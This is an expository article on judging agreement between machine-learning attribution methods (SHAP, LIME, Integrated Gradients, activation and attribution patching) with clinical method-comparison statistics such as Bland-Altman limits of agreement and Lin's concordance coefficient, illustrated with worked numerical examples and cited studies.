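# Judging agreement between interpretability methods with clinical method-comparison statistics

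## Attribution scores and the comparison of measuring methods

An attribution method scores how much each feature of a machine-learning model's input, or each internal part of the model, contributed to the model's output. Researchers use these scores to explain single predictions, find faults in models and identify which parts of a neural network carry out a given task. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

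Researchers usually measure how well two methods match with a correlation coefficient or top-k overlap. A correlation coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line or, in its rank version, how similarly they order the items. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring items that the two methods have in common. If seven of one method's top ten items also appear in the other's top ten, the overlap is 0.7.

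Medicine has a similar problem when comparing blood-pressure cuffs or lung-function meters. Since the 1980s, medical statisticians have addressed it with other tools, based on the differences between two instruments' readings of the same patient.

### One prediction, and five methods of scoring

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that uses a list of features from a patient's history to predict that the patient has the flu. An attribution method marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

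Suppose the model gives this patient a 0.80 probability of flu, while its average over all patients is 0.10. An attribution method might divide the gap of 0.70 into attribution scores of +0.45 for sneezing, +0.35 for headache and −0.10 for the absence of fatigue. A doctor can use these scores to judge whether the model relied on sensible symptoms, and so whether to trust this prediction.

Methods compute these numbers differently. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average output and adds the features one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes at each step. The change can depend on the order in which features are added, so a feature's SHAP score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores are in the units of the model's output (probability for the flu model, money for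 a model of house prices), and they add up to the actual output minus the average output.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, makes many copies of the input with some features switched off and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. A feature's score is its coefficient in that formula, which is roughly how much the predicted probability changes when the feature is present. Users can instead fit the formula to logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before it converts them to probabilities. The coefficients then describe changes in logits, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, and these relate less directly to the probability that a user sees.

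Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method compares the real input with a baseline, which is an uninformative input such as a black image. It averages each feature's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes, along a straight line from the baseline to the real input. Multiplying this average by the change in the feature's value from baseline to real input gives the feature's score, in units of the model's output. The scores add up to the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline, a property known as completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which builds on the method, defines the baseline as an input on which the model's score is near zero. With such a baseline, the attribution scores account for almost the whole output.

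Activation patching and attribution patching assign scores to a network's internal components, such as neurons or attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text). A component's activation is the value it computes on a particular input. Activation patching replaces that activation with its value from another input, reruns the model and records the change in output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two answers.

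The recorded change is often a change in logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a competing one, according to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention among the other names for activation patching.

Activation patching is slow because it reruns the model for each component. Attribution patching estimates the same effect faster, by multiplying the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient of the chosen output measure with respect to that activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored all the connections between components using two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. These scores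 have the same units as activation patching scores, but they rely on a linear approximation that can miss the true effect.

### How medicine came to compare instruments

Doctors often cannot directly measure what they want to know. For example, stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, is difficult or impossible to measure directly without harming the patient. Researchers therefore test a new instrument against an established one, the reference method, whose own readings may be wrong. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) distinguishes this situation from calibration, in which the investigator knows the true quantity or has a highly accurate measurement of it. Bland and Altman wrote for people who did not have a gold standard, a reference method whose result everyone accepts as the true value.

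J. Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, medical statisticians in London, each ran into the problem separately around 1978, as they recount in their retrospective *Agreed Statistics* (2012). A cardiologist brought Bland a paper and said, "There's something wrong with this, but I don't know what ..." The paper compared two ways of measuring stroke volume, one with injected dye and one with electrical impedance. The two sets of readings correlated significantly across a group of patients. The investigators had also taken several pairs of readings from each of 20 patients, and the correlation within a single patient was significant in only one of them. The investigators concluded that the two methods did not agree.

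Bland saw that the conclusion did not follow. If one person's stroke volume stays constant, repeated readings vary only through measurement error, and there is no reason for the errors of two separate instruments to correlate. Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 at the usual 5% level, so the investigators would have got this result however well or badly the instruments agreed.

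In a contrasting example from Altman, two observers in a knee study measured the circumference of patients' legs. Their results had a correlation of 0.99 even for the least reliable measurement, taken 15 cm above the kneecap. Most of that correlation arose because some people have thicker legs than others, so it showed very little about how much the observers' measurements of the same leg differed.

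The two presented a paper at a statistics conference in 1981 and published it in *The Statistician* in 1983. They later wrote in *Comparing Methods of Clinical Measurement* (1992) that the paper dealt mostly with the wrong analyses then in wide use, described their own proposal fairly briefly, and was too mathematical for applied researchers. Measurement researchers, they said in *Agreed Statistics*, "just carried on correlating." So they wrote a second version for doctors, with a worked example, and sent it to *The Lancet*.

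For the example, Bland asked 17 colleagues and relatives to blow into two meters, one large and one small, that measure peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. One person's first reading was 178 litres per minute on the large meter and 259 on the small one, even though the correlation between the meters was 0.94, which most researchers of the time would have taken as proof of agreement.

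The 1986 paper gives several reasons why correlation can be high while agreement is poor. Two methods agree when their values for the same item are close, in the units of measurement. Correlation is perfect whenever the paired readings fall on a rising straight line, but agreement is perfect only when the two readings are equal every time. Bland and Altman imagined comparing the reading from a pair of calipers, which measures a double fold of skin, with half that reading. The correlation is exactly 1, but one number is always twice the other, so the two could not be used interchangeably in a patient's records.

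Correlation also depends on the spread of patients in the sample. The wider the spread, the higher the correlation, and investigators usually recruit a wide spread on purpose. The two meters had a correlation of 0.88 among people with a peak flow below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above it. Both figures are lower than the 0.94 for the whole group, although the meters cannot agree worse in both halves than they do overall. A significance test does not help either, since it only shows that the two readings are related, which is almost certainly true of two instruments built to measure the same thing.

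Bland and Altman instead asked how much the new instrument was likely to differ from the old one on the same patient. If two flow meters rarely differ by more than 10 litres per minute, a doctor can use either, because a difference that small would not change the treatment. If they can differ by 100, the new meter probably can't replace the old one. The largest harmless difference, called the tolerance, is a matter of clinical judgment, and Bland and Altman advised investigators to settle it before collecting the data.

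Their analysis subtracts one reading from the other for each patient. The average of these differences estimates the bias, and their spread gives the limits of agreement, a range that should hold about 95% of the differences. For the two flow meters, the small one might read about 80 litres per minute below the large one or 76 above it, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable for clinical use. They also compared two devices for measuring oxygen in the blood. The newer device read slightly lower on average, and this bias was statistically detectable, but the limits of agreement were only −2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, narrow enough for the new device to replace the old. Two such methods are interchangeable, meaning that any difference between them is too small to matter for the stated purpose.

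Others had objected to correlation before Altman and Bland. In a further retrospective, *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, the two credit the anatomist and statistician Donald Mainland, who criticised it in 1955. They also quote the clinical chemists Westgard and Hunt, who wrote in 1973 that the correlation coefficient was "of no practical use" for comparison data. The *Lancet* paper added a simple replacement, in a journal that people who build and test instruments read.

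Limits of agreement became widely used but did not fully replace correlation. In *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2012) reviewed 210 comparison studies from 2007 to 2009. Of these, 178 used limits of agreement and 58 used correlation coefficients, while 20 relied entirely on correlation or other analyses that the reviewers considered inappropriate. The share using limits of agreement may be somewhat inflated because Zaki and colleagues searched for papers containing the word "agreement", and researchers who know the word are more likely to know the method.

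### From patients to features

To use these tools on attribution scores, one has to decide what plays the part of the patient, the instrument and so on. The natural correspondence is this:

| In the clinic | With attribution scores |
|---|---|
| Patient | Input feature or component |
| Measuring instrument | Attribution method |
| Reading on one patient | Score for one feature or component |
| Established instrument | Attribution method that serves as the reference |
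| Clinical decision | Use that someone makes of the score |

In the flu example, the methods measure the symptom, not the patient. SHAP and LIME each give sneezing a score, just as each flow meter gives the same person a reading.

The last row matters most because we can't tell which differences are harmless without knowing what decision the scores will inform. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. An engineer with those scores might delete these words and retrain the model, so a difference between two methods matters if it changes which words the engineer deletes. Syed and colleagues sorted the connections in a network by the size of their scores and kept the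 top k as the circuit, the part of the network that performs the task. For that use, a difference matters if it changes which connections are kept.

The correspondence may fail in at least three places. One is the unit of measurement. Two flow meters both report litres per minute, but attribution scores have no agreed unit and may be probabilities, logits or changes in logit difference. Medicine has this problem too, and in *Agreed Statistics* Bland and Altman remark that a depression score of 21 means nothing until one knows which questionnaire produced it.

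The patients in a clinical study are separate people, whereas a single input can yield hundreds of attribution scores. Under completeness, those scores must also add up to a fixed total, so a higher score for one feature means lower scores elsewhere.

Random error is the remaining difficulty. A person who blows into a meter twice gets two slightly different readings, and much of the clinical analysis is about that scatter. LIME has similar scatter because it draws its altered copies at random. Integrated Gradients has no random step, so with the same model, input, baseline and settings, it should return the same scores every time, apart from tiny rounding effects.

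The clinical tools may still be usable, because a method without random error can differ from another method by an amount worth knowing, and two sets of scores can sometimes be put on a common scale. The open questions are whether difference plots, limits of agreement, estimates of bias, repeatability studies and tests of interchangeability can replace correlation and top-k overlap for comparing attribution methods, and for which pairs of methods their assumptions hold.

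## What correlation and top-k overlap show, and what they miss

Every measure of correlation or overlap ignores some of the information in the scores. This is harmless when nobody needs that information, but it can hide a large error. In an invented example, a researcher scores eight components of a network twice, once with activation patching and once with attribution patching, and records both scores as changes in logit difference.

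| Component | Activation patching | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| G | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| H | 1.20 | 0.79 |

Attribution patching ranks all eight components correctly but underestimates the large effects. For component H, which has the largest effect, its estimate of 0.79 logits is about a third lower than the 1.20 from activation patching.

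### Three correlation coefficients

The coefficient based on a straight line is Pearson's r. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations (SDs):

r = cov(x, y) / (SD(x) × SD(y))

The covariance is large when components that score above average on one method also score above average on the other. For the eight pairs, r is 0.996. The value of r doesn't change if we add the same amount to all of one method's scores or multiply them all by the same positive number, which is why Bland and Altman's halved caliper readings correlated perfectly.

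Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's coefficient, τ (tau), is the share of all item pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The eight components form 28 pairs, and the two methods order all 28 alike, so τ and Spearman's coefficient are both 1. Stretching or squeezing a method's scores, even unevenly, changes neither coefficient as long as the order stays the same.

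This kind of uneven compression also occurs in medicine. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, altered two raters' measurements so that one rater's were too high for small values and too low for large ones. Spearman's coefficient barely changed, going from 0.93 to 0.94.

Researchers sometimes take a high correlation to mean that two sets of effects match in size. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction, for example from "left" to "right", and used activation patching and attribution patching to find which layers the change affected. For one model, GR00T N1.7, the effects from the two methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman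 correlation of 0.972. They concluded that attribution patching closely approximates "both the magnitude and rank-ordering" of the activation-patching effects.

The correlations support the claim about order but not the claim about magnitude. Both would be the same if every attribution patching score were a tenth as large. Checking magnitude requires comparing the scores themselves. Wulff and Cangelosi did this for the second model, π0.5, by plotting one set of effects against the other, and saw that attribution patching underestimated the effect of most layers. The Pearson correlation for that model was only 0.089, so a reader would have been suspicious even without the plot, but underestimation is harder to notice when the correlation is high.

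### The same errors, a different correlation

As with the flow meters, correlation rises with the spread of the items. A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose that two methods measure the same true effects, and that each adds its own random error with an SD of 0.1 logits. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true effects, then

r = var(true effects) / (var(true effects) + var(error))

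If the true effects have an SD of 0.3 logits, the correlation is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.90. If their SD is 0.1, it falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 0.50. But the methods are equally accurate in both cases, and the differences between their scores still have an SD of about 0.14 logits, because subtracting the scores cancels out the true effect.

A researcher who scores every component in a network, including a few with very large effects, tends to report a higher correlation than one who scores only the components of a single layer. Readers can't tell from the two coefficients whether the methods worked better in the study of the whole network.

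Two methods can correlate almost perfectly and still disagree too much to be interchangeable. In *Application of Bland-Altman Method in Comparing Transrectal and Transabdominal Ultrasonography*, Babaei Jandaghi, Shakiba and colleagues (2015) measured the prostate volume of 40 patients with two kinds of ultrasound. The correlation was 0.99, but the limits of agreement ran from −6.86 to 9.84 mL. They had set a tolerance of 5 mL, so they advised against replacing one method with the other. The correlation was high because the patients' volumes, with an SD of about 25 mL, varied much more than the errors. In a group with an SD of 5 mL, the same errors would have produced a correlation of only about 0.73, assuming the two methods had equal and independent errors.

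### Six measures built from interviews

Most work on disagreement between attribution methods measures order and overlap. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains why practitioners like these measures. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

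The researchers asked 25 participants what counts as a disagreement between methods. Twenty-one said that it was a disagreement if the top features differed, and 18 if the top features came in a different order. Nineteen mentioned a difference in sign, including one who had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another. Sixteen looked at the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score. But 24 of the 25 thought that the scores could not be compared directly across methods.

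Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Each has a maximum of 1, which means full agreement on whatever the measure considers.

| Measure | What it computes | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that the two methods have in common | New order or new signs within the top k |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that hold the same position in both lists | New signs |
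| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that are in both lists with the same sign | New order within the top k |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k with the same position and the same sign | New sizes, if order and signs stay |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for features that the user picks | New sizes, if the order stays |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of the picked features that both methods put in the same order | New sizes, if the order stays |

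Feature agreement is another name for top-k overlap. The first four measures rank features by absolute score and ignore those below the top k. Without ties, pairwise rank agreement equals (1 + τ) / 2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient, so the two contain the same information.

All six stay the same if one method multiplies all its scores by the same positive number. But adding a constant can reorder a list ranked by absolute value when some scores are negative. For example, −0.5 ranks above 0.4, but adding 0.2 to both gives −0.3 and 0.6, which reverses their order.

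All six measures equal 1 at every k for the eight components. Even signed rank agreement, the strictest of the top-k measures, cannot detect that the largest effect is a third too small.

The study then applied the measures to six methods. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by sampling. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The models were typical of the time and included the image classifier ResNet-18 and a small neural network for COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants with seven features.

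Agreement varied widely. On the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole patches of similar pixels and agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

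On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the feature's value. Agreement between the two pairs was poor, possibly because they measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

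### The choice of k, and overlap by chance

Two unrelated methods will share some top features by chance. If each picks k of n features at random, the expected overlap is k/n of each method's picks. An overlap therefore means little unless k and n are known.

The COMPAS analysis used the top five of seven features. Random lists would have an average overlap of 5/7, or 0.71. The overlap cannot fall below 0.6, since any two sets of five from seven features have at least three in common. Rank agreement has a much lower chance level, 1/n for n features or 0.14 here, because a feature must be in the same position in both lists. Krishna and colleagues found that feature agreement tended to be higher than rank agreement, but chance alone would produce much of that gap.

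Radiologists have a similar problem when two of them sort images into categories. As Geijer and colleagues explain, the plain percentage of matching answers overstates agreement because it ignores chance. Cohen's kappa, a common remedy, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the largest value it could have. For top-k overlap this gives

(overlap − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

The result is 0 for chance-level overlap and 1 for identical lists.

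Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked its features by their average importance under SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, an overlap of 0.80. But the model had only 17 features, so two random rankings would overlap by 0.59 on average and would share eight or more of their top ten about 5% of the time. The kappa correction for chance reduces 0.80 to 0.51.

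The methods agreed less about order. Kendall's coefficient for the eight shared features was 0.43, meaning that SHAP and LIME ordered 20 of the 28 pairs alike and 8 differently. With so few features, a result like this could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The calculation also leaves out the most striking disagreement. LIME ranked outright home ownership first, but SHAP ranked it eleventh, so it was not among the shared eight.

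Overlap also depends on k. The overlap between SHAP and LIME was 0.80 for the top ten features but only one third for the top three. The top-three figure is more relevant to Pratama and Tseng's system, which put the two methods' scores on a common scale, averaged them, and passed only the top four features to a language model to write an explanation. Pratama and Tseng similarly warned that averaging two rankings that disagree about order produces a third ranking that is not a consensus.

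Overlap and correlation can disagree about which methods are most alike. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* (Ahmad, Lashari and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 200 small images of clothing. It measured the overlap between the methods' top 78 pixels out of the 784 in each image.

| Pair of methods | Spearman | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.63 | 27.5% |
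| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | 0.37 | 34.3% |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.22 | 17.1% |

Integrated Gradients is closest to LIME by Spearman's coefficient but closest to SHAP by top-k overlap. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on which pixels are in the top 10% but disagree on their order. That may be true, but the Spearman coefficient covers all 784 pixels, so the low value for this pair could just as well come from the 706 pixels outside the top 10%.

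They compare each overlap with chance, which is good practice. Random choice would give 9.9%, so an overlap of 27.5% is nearly three times as high. But random choice is an easy standard to beat here. Two methods would beat it if both simply scored the garment above the black background, even if they didn't agree on which part of the garment matters.

### Many scores near zero

Often only a few components matter for a task and the rest score close to zero. Suppose the network in the example has 92 more components that do nothing, and each method gives them small random scores, with an SD of 0.01 logits. The two methods still rank the eight that matter in the same order. Pearson's r stays at about 0.99, because the large scores dominate it. But the other 92 components are in random order and make up most of the list, so Spearman's coefficient falls from 1 to about 0.22 and Kendall's to about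 0.15.

Top-k overlap avoids the noise if k is right. At k = 8 the overlap is still 1. At k = 50, most of each list is noise, and the overlap drops to about 0.54, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance. In practice, nobody knows the right k beforehand.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of this. Six methods scored the words of a review that called a film "about as interesting as an insurance commercial". The coloured maps of the scores looked fairly similar, and almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average Kendall coefficient between the methods was 0.01. Neely and colleagues note that comparing only the top k words is a natural remedy, but that it is hard to find a rule for choosing k that works across models, tasks and datasets.

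### Agreement is not a test of quality

The film review example was part of a debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. These weights control how much a network draws on each word. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace compared them with the scores of other attribution methods, found a weak correlation, and concluded that attention weights do not explain predictions. Others then proposed new kinds of attention and cited higher correlations as evidence that these were better explanations.

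*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) applied the same test to the established methods. It used LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those on a reference input) and two approximations of SHAP on models trained on five language datasets. The average Kendall coefficient between these methods, excluding pairs in which one method builds on the other, was 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. A coefficient of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

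Neely and colleagues argue that a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar, unless the true ranking is known from some other source. If agreement were the test, at most one of the methods could be close to a correct explanation of DistilBERT, and nobody could say which. But comparing a new method with an established one assumes that there is one ideal ranking and that the established method is near it. A ranking of words describes only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful to it. People also sometimes cannot name the ideal ranking, for example when two words together make a sentence a contradiction and neither is clearly more important.

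This objection is right, and it also applies to the clinical tools, because two flow meters can agree closely and both be wrong. Replacing correlation with a better measure of agreement would therefore not answer it.

Disagreement can still be informative when two methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity. The two approximations of SHAP in the study, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, had an average Kendall coefficient of only 0.28 across models and tasks. Neely and colleagues point out that the two therefore can't be assumed to be interchangeable, though this doesn't make either of them wrong. If both use the same baseline and estimate the same SHAP scores, a large difference between their results means at least one is inaccurate. A rank correlation can't show how large the difference is, though, because many tiny differences among words that hardly matter can also produce a low value.

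### Lin's concordance coefficient

One repair is to keep a single number between −1 and 1 but make it fall when the scores differ in size. Lin proposed such a number in 1989, the concordance correlation coefficient, and Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, reviews it along with its many later variants. The formula is

2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

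Unlike Pearson's r, Lin's coefficient is 1 only when the two scores are equal for every item.

For the eight components, the average score is 0.575 by activation patching and 0.425 by attribution patching. The variances are 0.1369 and 0.0542, and the covariance is 0.0858. The coefficient is therefore 0.1715 / 0.2135, or about 0.80. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variances and covariance, as Vallejos does, gives 0.81.)

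The coefficient is also the product of Pearson's r and a correction for bias, which is 1 when the two methods have the same mean and SD, and smaller otherwise. Here r is 0.996 and the correction is 0.81, so almost all of the coefficient's shortfall from 1 comes from attribution patching's smaller scores, and hardly any from scatter around a straight line. This improves on the correlations and overlaps above, which were all at or near 1 despite the difference in scores.

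But Lin's coefficient still depends on how widely the effects are spread. It equals Pearson's r when the two methods have the same mean and SD, so in the earlier case of two equally accurate methods, it is also 0.90 for the widely spread effects and 0.50 for the narrowly spread ones.

Bias also lowers the coefficient less when the scores vary more. Vallejos derives an approximation in which a small constant shift lowers the coefficient by the square of the shift divided by twice the variance of the scores. If one method's scores are always exactly 0.15 logits higher than the other's, the coefficient is 0.89 when the scores have an SD of 0.3 and 0.47 when they have an SD of 0.1.

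With attribution scores, Lin's coefficient is easy to increase by accident. If we add 92 components that both methods score as exactly zero to the earlier eight, the coefficient rises from 0.80 to 0.94, although attribution patching still understates the largest effect by a third. A study of a whole network could therefore report much better concordance than a study of its important components, using the same two methods. The intraclass correlation, which clinical researchers often use for repeated measurements, depends on spread in the same way.

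The coefficient also has no units. A researcher cannot tell from a value of 0.80 whether the scores typically differ by 0.01 logits or by 1, and so cannot check it against a tolerance.

### When order is enough

There is still a good case for comparing ranks. If two methods have different units and nobody knows how to convert them, a difference of 0.2 between their scores is meaningless, but their rankings can still be compared. Most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought it made no sense to compare the raw scores of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Ahmad and colleagues chose Spearman's coefficient because their three methods produced scores on different scales.

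Ranks are also enough when people use only the order. Syed and colleagues, for instance, kept the k connections with the largest scores as their circuit. Top-k overlap at the same k directly measures the share of that circuit that would stay the same if the researcher switched methods. In the invented example, the overlap is 1 at every k, so attribution patching could replace activation patching for choosing the top components, and it would be much faster.

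Neither argument covers every use of the scores in that example. Activation patching and attribution patching both give scores in logits, so the scores can be compared directly, and many uses depend on their size. Suppose the researcher keeps every component with an effect above 0.5 logits instead of a fixed number of components. Using activation patching, the researcher would keep components E, F, G and H. Using attribution patching, the researcher would drop E because its score is 0.47.

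## Whether two attribution methods measure the same quantity

Comparing the sizes of scores makes sense only if both methods measure the same thing. Measurement scientists call the quantity a method is meant to measure the measurand, and its definition has to be precise enough for two methods to share it. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure have the same unit but are different measurands. Systolic pressure is the peak as the heart beats, and diastolic pressure is the lowest point between beats, so a patient's readings can be 120 and 80 without either being wrong.

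The argument for caution with attribution methods runs as follows:

1. An average difference between two methods is a bias, and limits of agreement describe measurement error, only if both methods aim at one measurand and report it in one unit.
2. Many pairs of attribution methods have different measurands, different units, or both.
3. For those pairs, a difference between two scores is not an error in either.

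Two methods can measure the same quantity in different ways. For example, injected dye and electrical impedance both estimate stroke volume, so if their readings differ, at least one is wrong. If two methods share only a unit, we can still calculate limits of agreement to describe how far apart their scores tend to be, but we can't treat that difference as error, because the methods measure different quantities.

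### One function, five sets of scores

Exact methods can differ on a function as simple as f = x₁·x₂² + x₁, with the output in logits. The output is 4 at the input being scored, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, and 0 at the baseline, where both features are zero.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Removing one feature | 4 | 2 | 6 |
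| Shapley values | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |

Consider the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(x₂² + 1) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero for both features. The gradient is x₂² + 1 = 2 for x₁ and 2x₁x₂ = 4 for x₂. Removing x₁ lowers the output from 4 to 0, and removing x₂ lowers it from 4 to 2. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over both orders in which the features can be added. x₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3, while x₂ adds 0 or 2, so its value is 1. Integrated Gradients averages each gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, which gives 4/3 for both features, and then multiplies by the feature values 2 and 1 to give attributions of 8/3 and 4/3.

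These scores are all exact, yet the methods disagree on which feature matters more. The gradient also has a different unit, logits per unit of the feature. If x₁ were a length in metres, switching to centimetres would cut its gradient from 2 to 0.02 and leave the other four scores for x₁ unchanged.

The removal scores and the Shapley values share a unit, and the removal score is exactly 1 logit higher for both features. A clinical analysis would report a bias of 1 with no scatter. The term x₁·x₂² contributes 2 logits that need both features to be present. The removal score for each feature includes all 2 logits, whereas each Shapley value includes half of them. The apparent bias is therefore half of the interaction between the features, which is a property of the function.

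### The choices that define the measurand

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to a few choices built into each method. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share those choices.

Researchers have to choose which output to explain, such as a logit or a probability. Increasing a logit by 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 to only 0.98, so no single factor converts scores for logits into scores for probabilities.

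Shapley values also depend on how absent features are handled. The table sets them to zero, but practitioners often average over real data instead, in one of two ways. Suppose the data contain only two inputs, (0, 0) and (2, 1), which are equally common. The interventional version draws the absent feature's value from the data regardless of the present feature's value, so it runs the function on combinations such as (2, 0) that never occur. It gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The conditional version averages only over inputs that match the present feature's value. Here each feature's value determines the other's, so the scores are 1 and 1. Both pairs add up to 2, which is the output (4) minus the average output (2).

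Changing the baseline can change the scores even when the total stays the same. The output is also 0 at (0, 1), but from that baseline both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give 4 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₂ no longer changes. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that Mamalakis and colleagues trained to predict average global temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the scores explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they are spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and the highest scores are over land and midlatitude oceans.

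In the table, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values use the same output, baseline and unit, and each method's attributions add up to 4. The methods differ only in the path from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients increases both features together, while the Shapley calculation changes one feature at a time and averages over the two possible orders.

LIME's scores depend on its perturbation distribution, meaning which altered copies of the input it uses and how it weights them. With two features there are four possible copies, including the unaltered one. A linear fit that weights all four equally gives scores of 3 and 1, which match the Shapley values. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight, the scores are 3.33 and 1.33. As the copy with both features off loses influence, the scores approach 4 and 2, which are the scores from removing one feature at a time. So the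 quantity LIME measures can change with a setting many users never look at.

Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step check before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Confirm that both methods score the same output and the same kind of feature, such as single pixels or whole patches.
2. Compare their baselines and their rules for absent features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a larger computing budget.
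4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks find no mismatch.

The check omits the path and the perturbation distribution, although Sarpong and Commey include both in their general principle. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values in the table would pass it and still differ. Adding the missing choices makes the check very strict, because two methods that share every choice and have negligible approximation error must give the same scores. Any remaining difference then comes from an overlooked choice or a software fault.

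### A test with known equations

Higgs and colleagues tested whether these distinctions matter for a trained network. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of fluid convection whose state is three numbers, x, y and z. The system is chaotic, but its equations are known exactly. A small neural network learned to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999.

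The researchers used seven methods from three families to score the effect of each input on each output at 500 points. The first family, sensitivity methods, contained only the plain gradient. The second, which has a baseline built into its formulas, contained gradient × input and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn, back to the inputs. The third, in which the user chooses the baseline, contained Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values.

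Higgs and colleagues calculated a benchmark for each family of methods by applying that family's type of formula to derivatives from the Lorenz equations instead of derivatives from the network. They compared every method with all three benchmarks.

| Measure | Matching benchmark | Mismatched benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of sizes, ignoring sign | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |
| Share of scores with the same sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |

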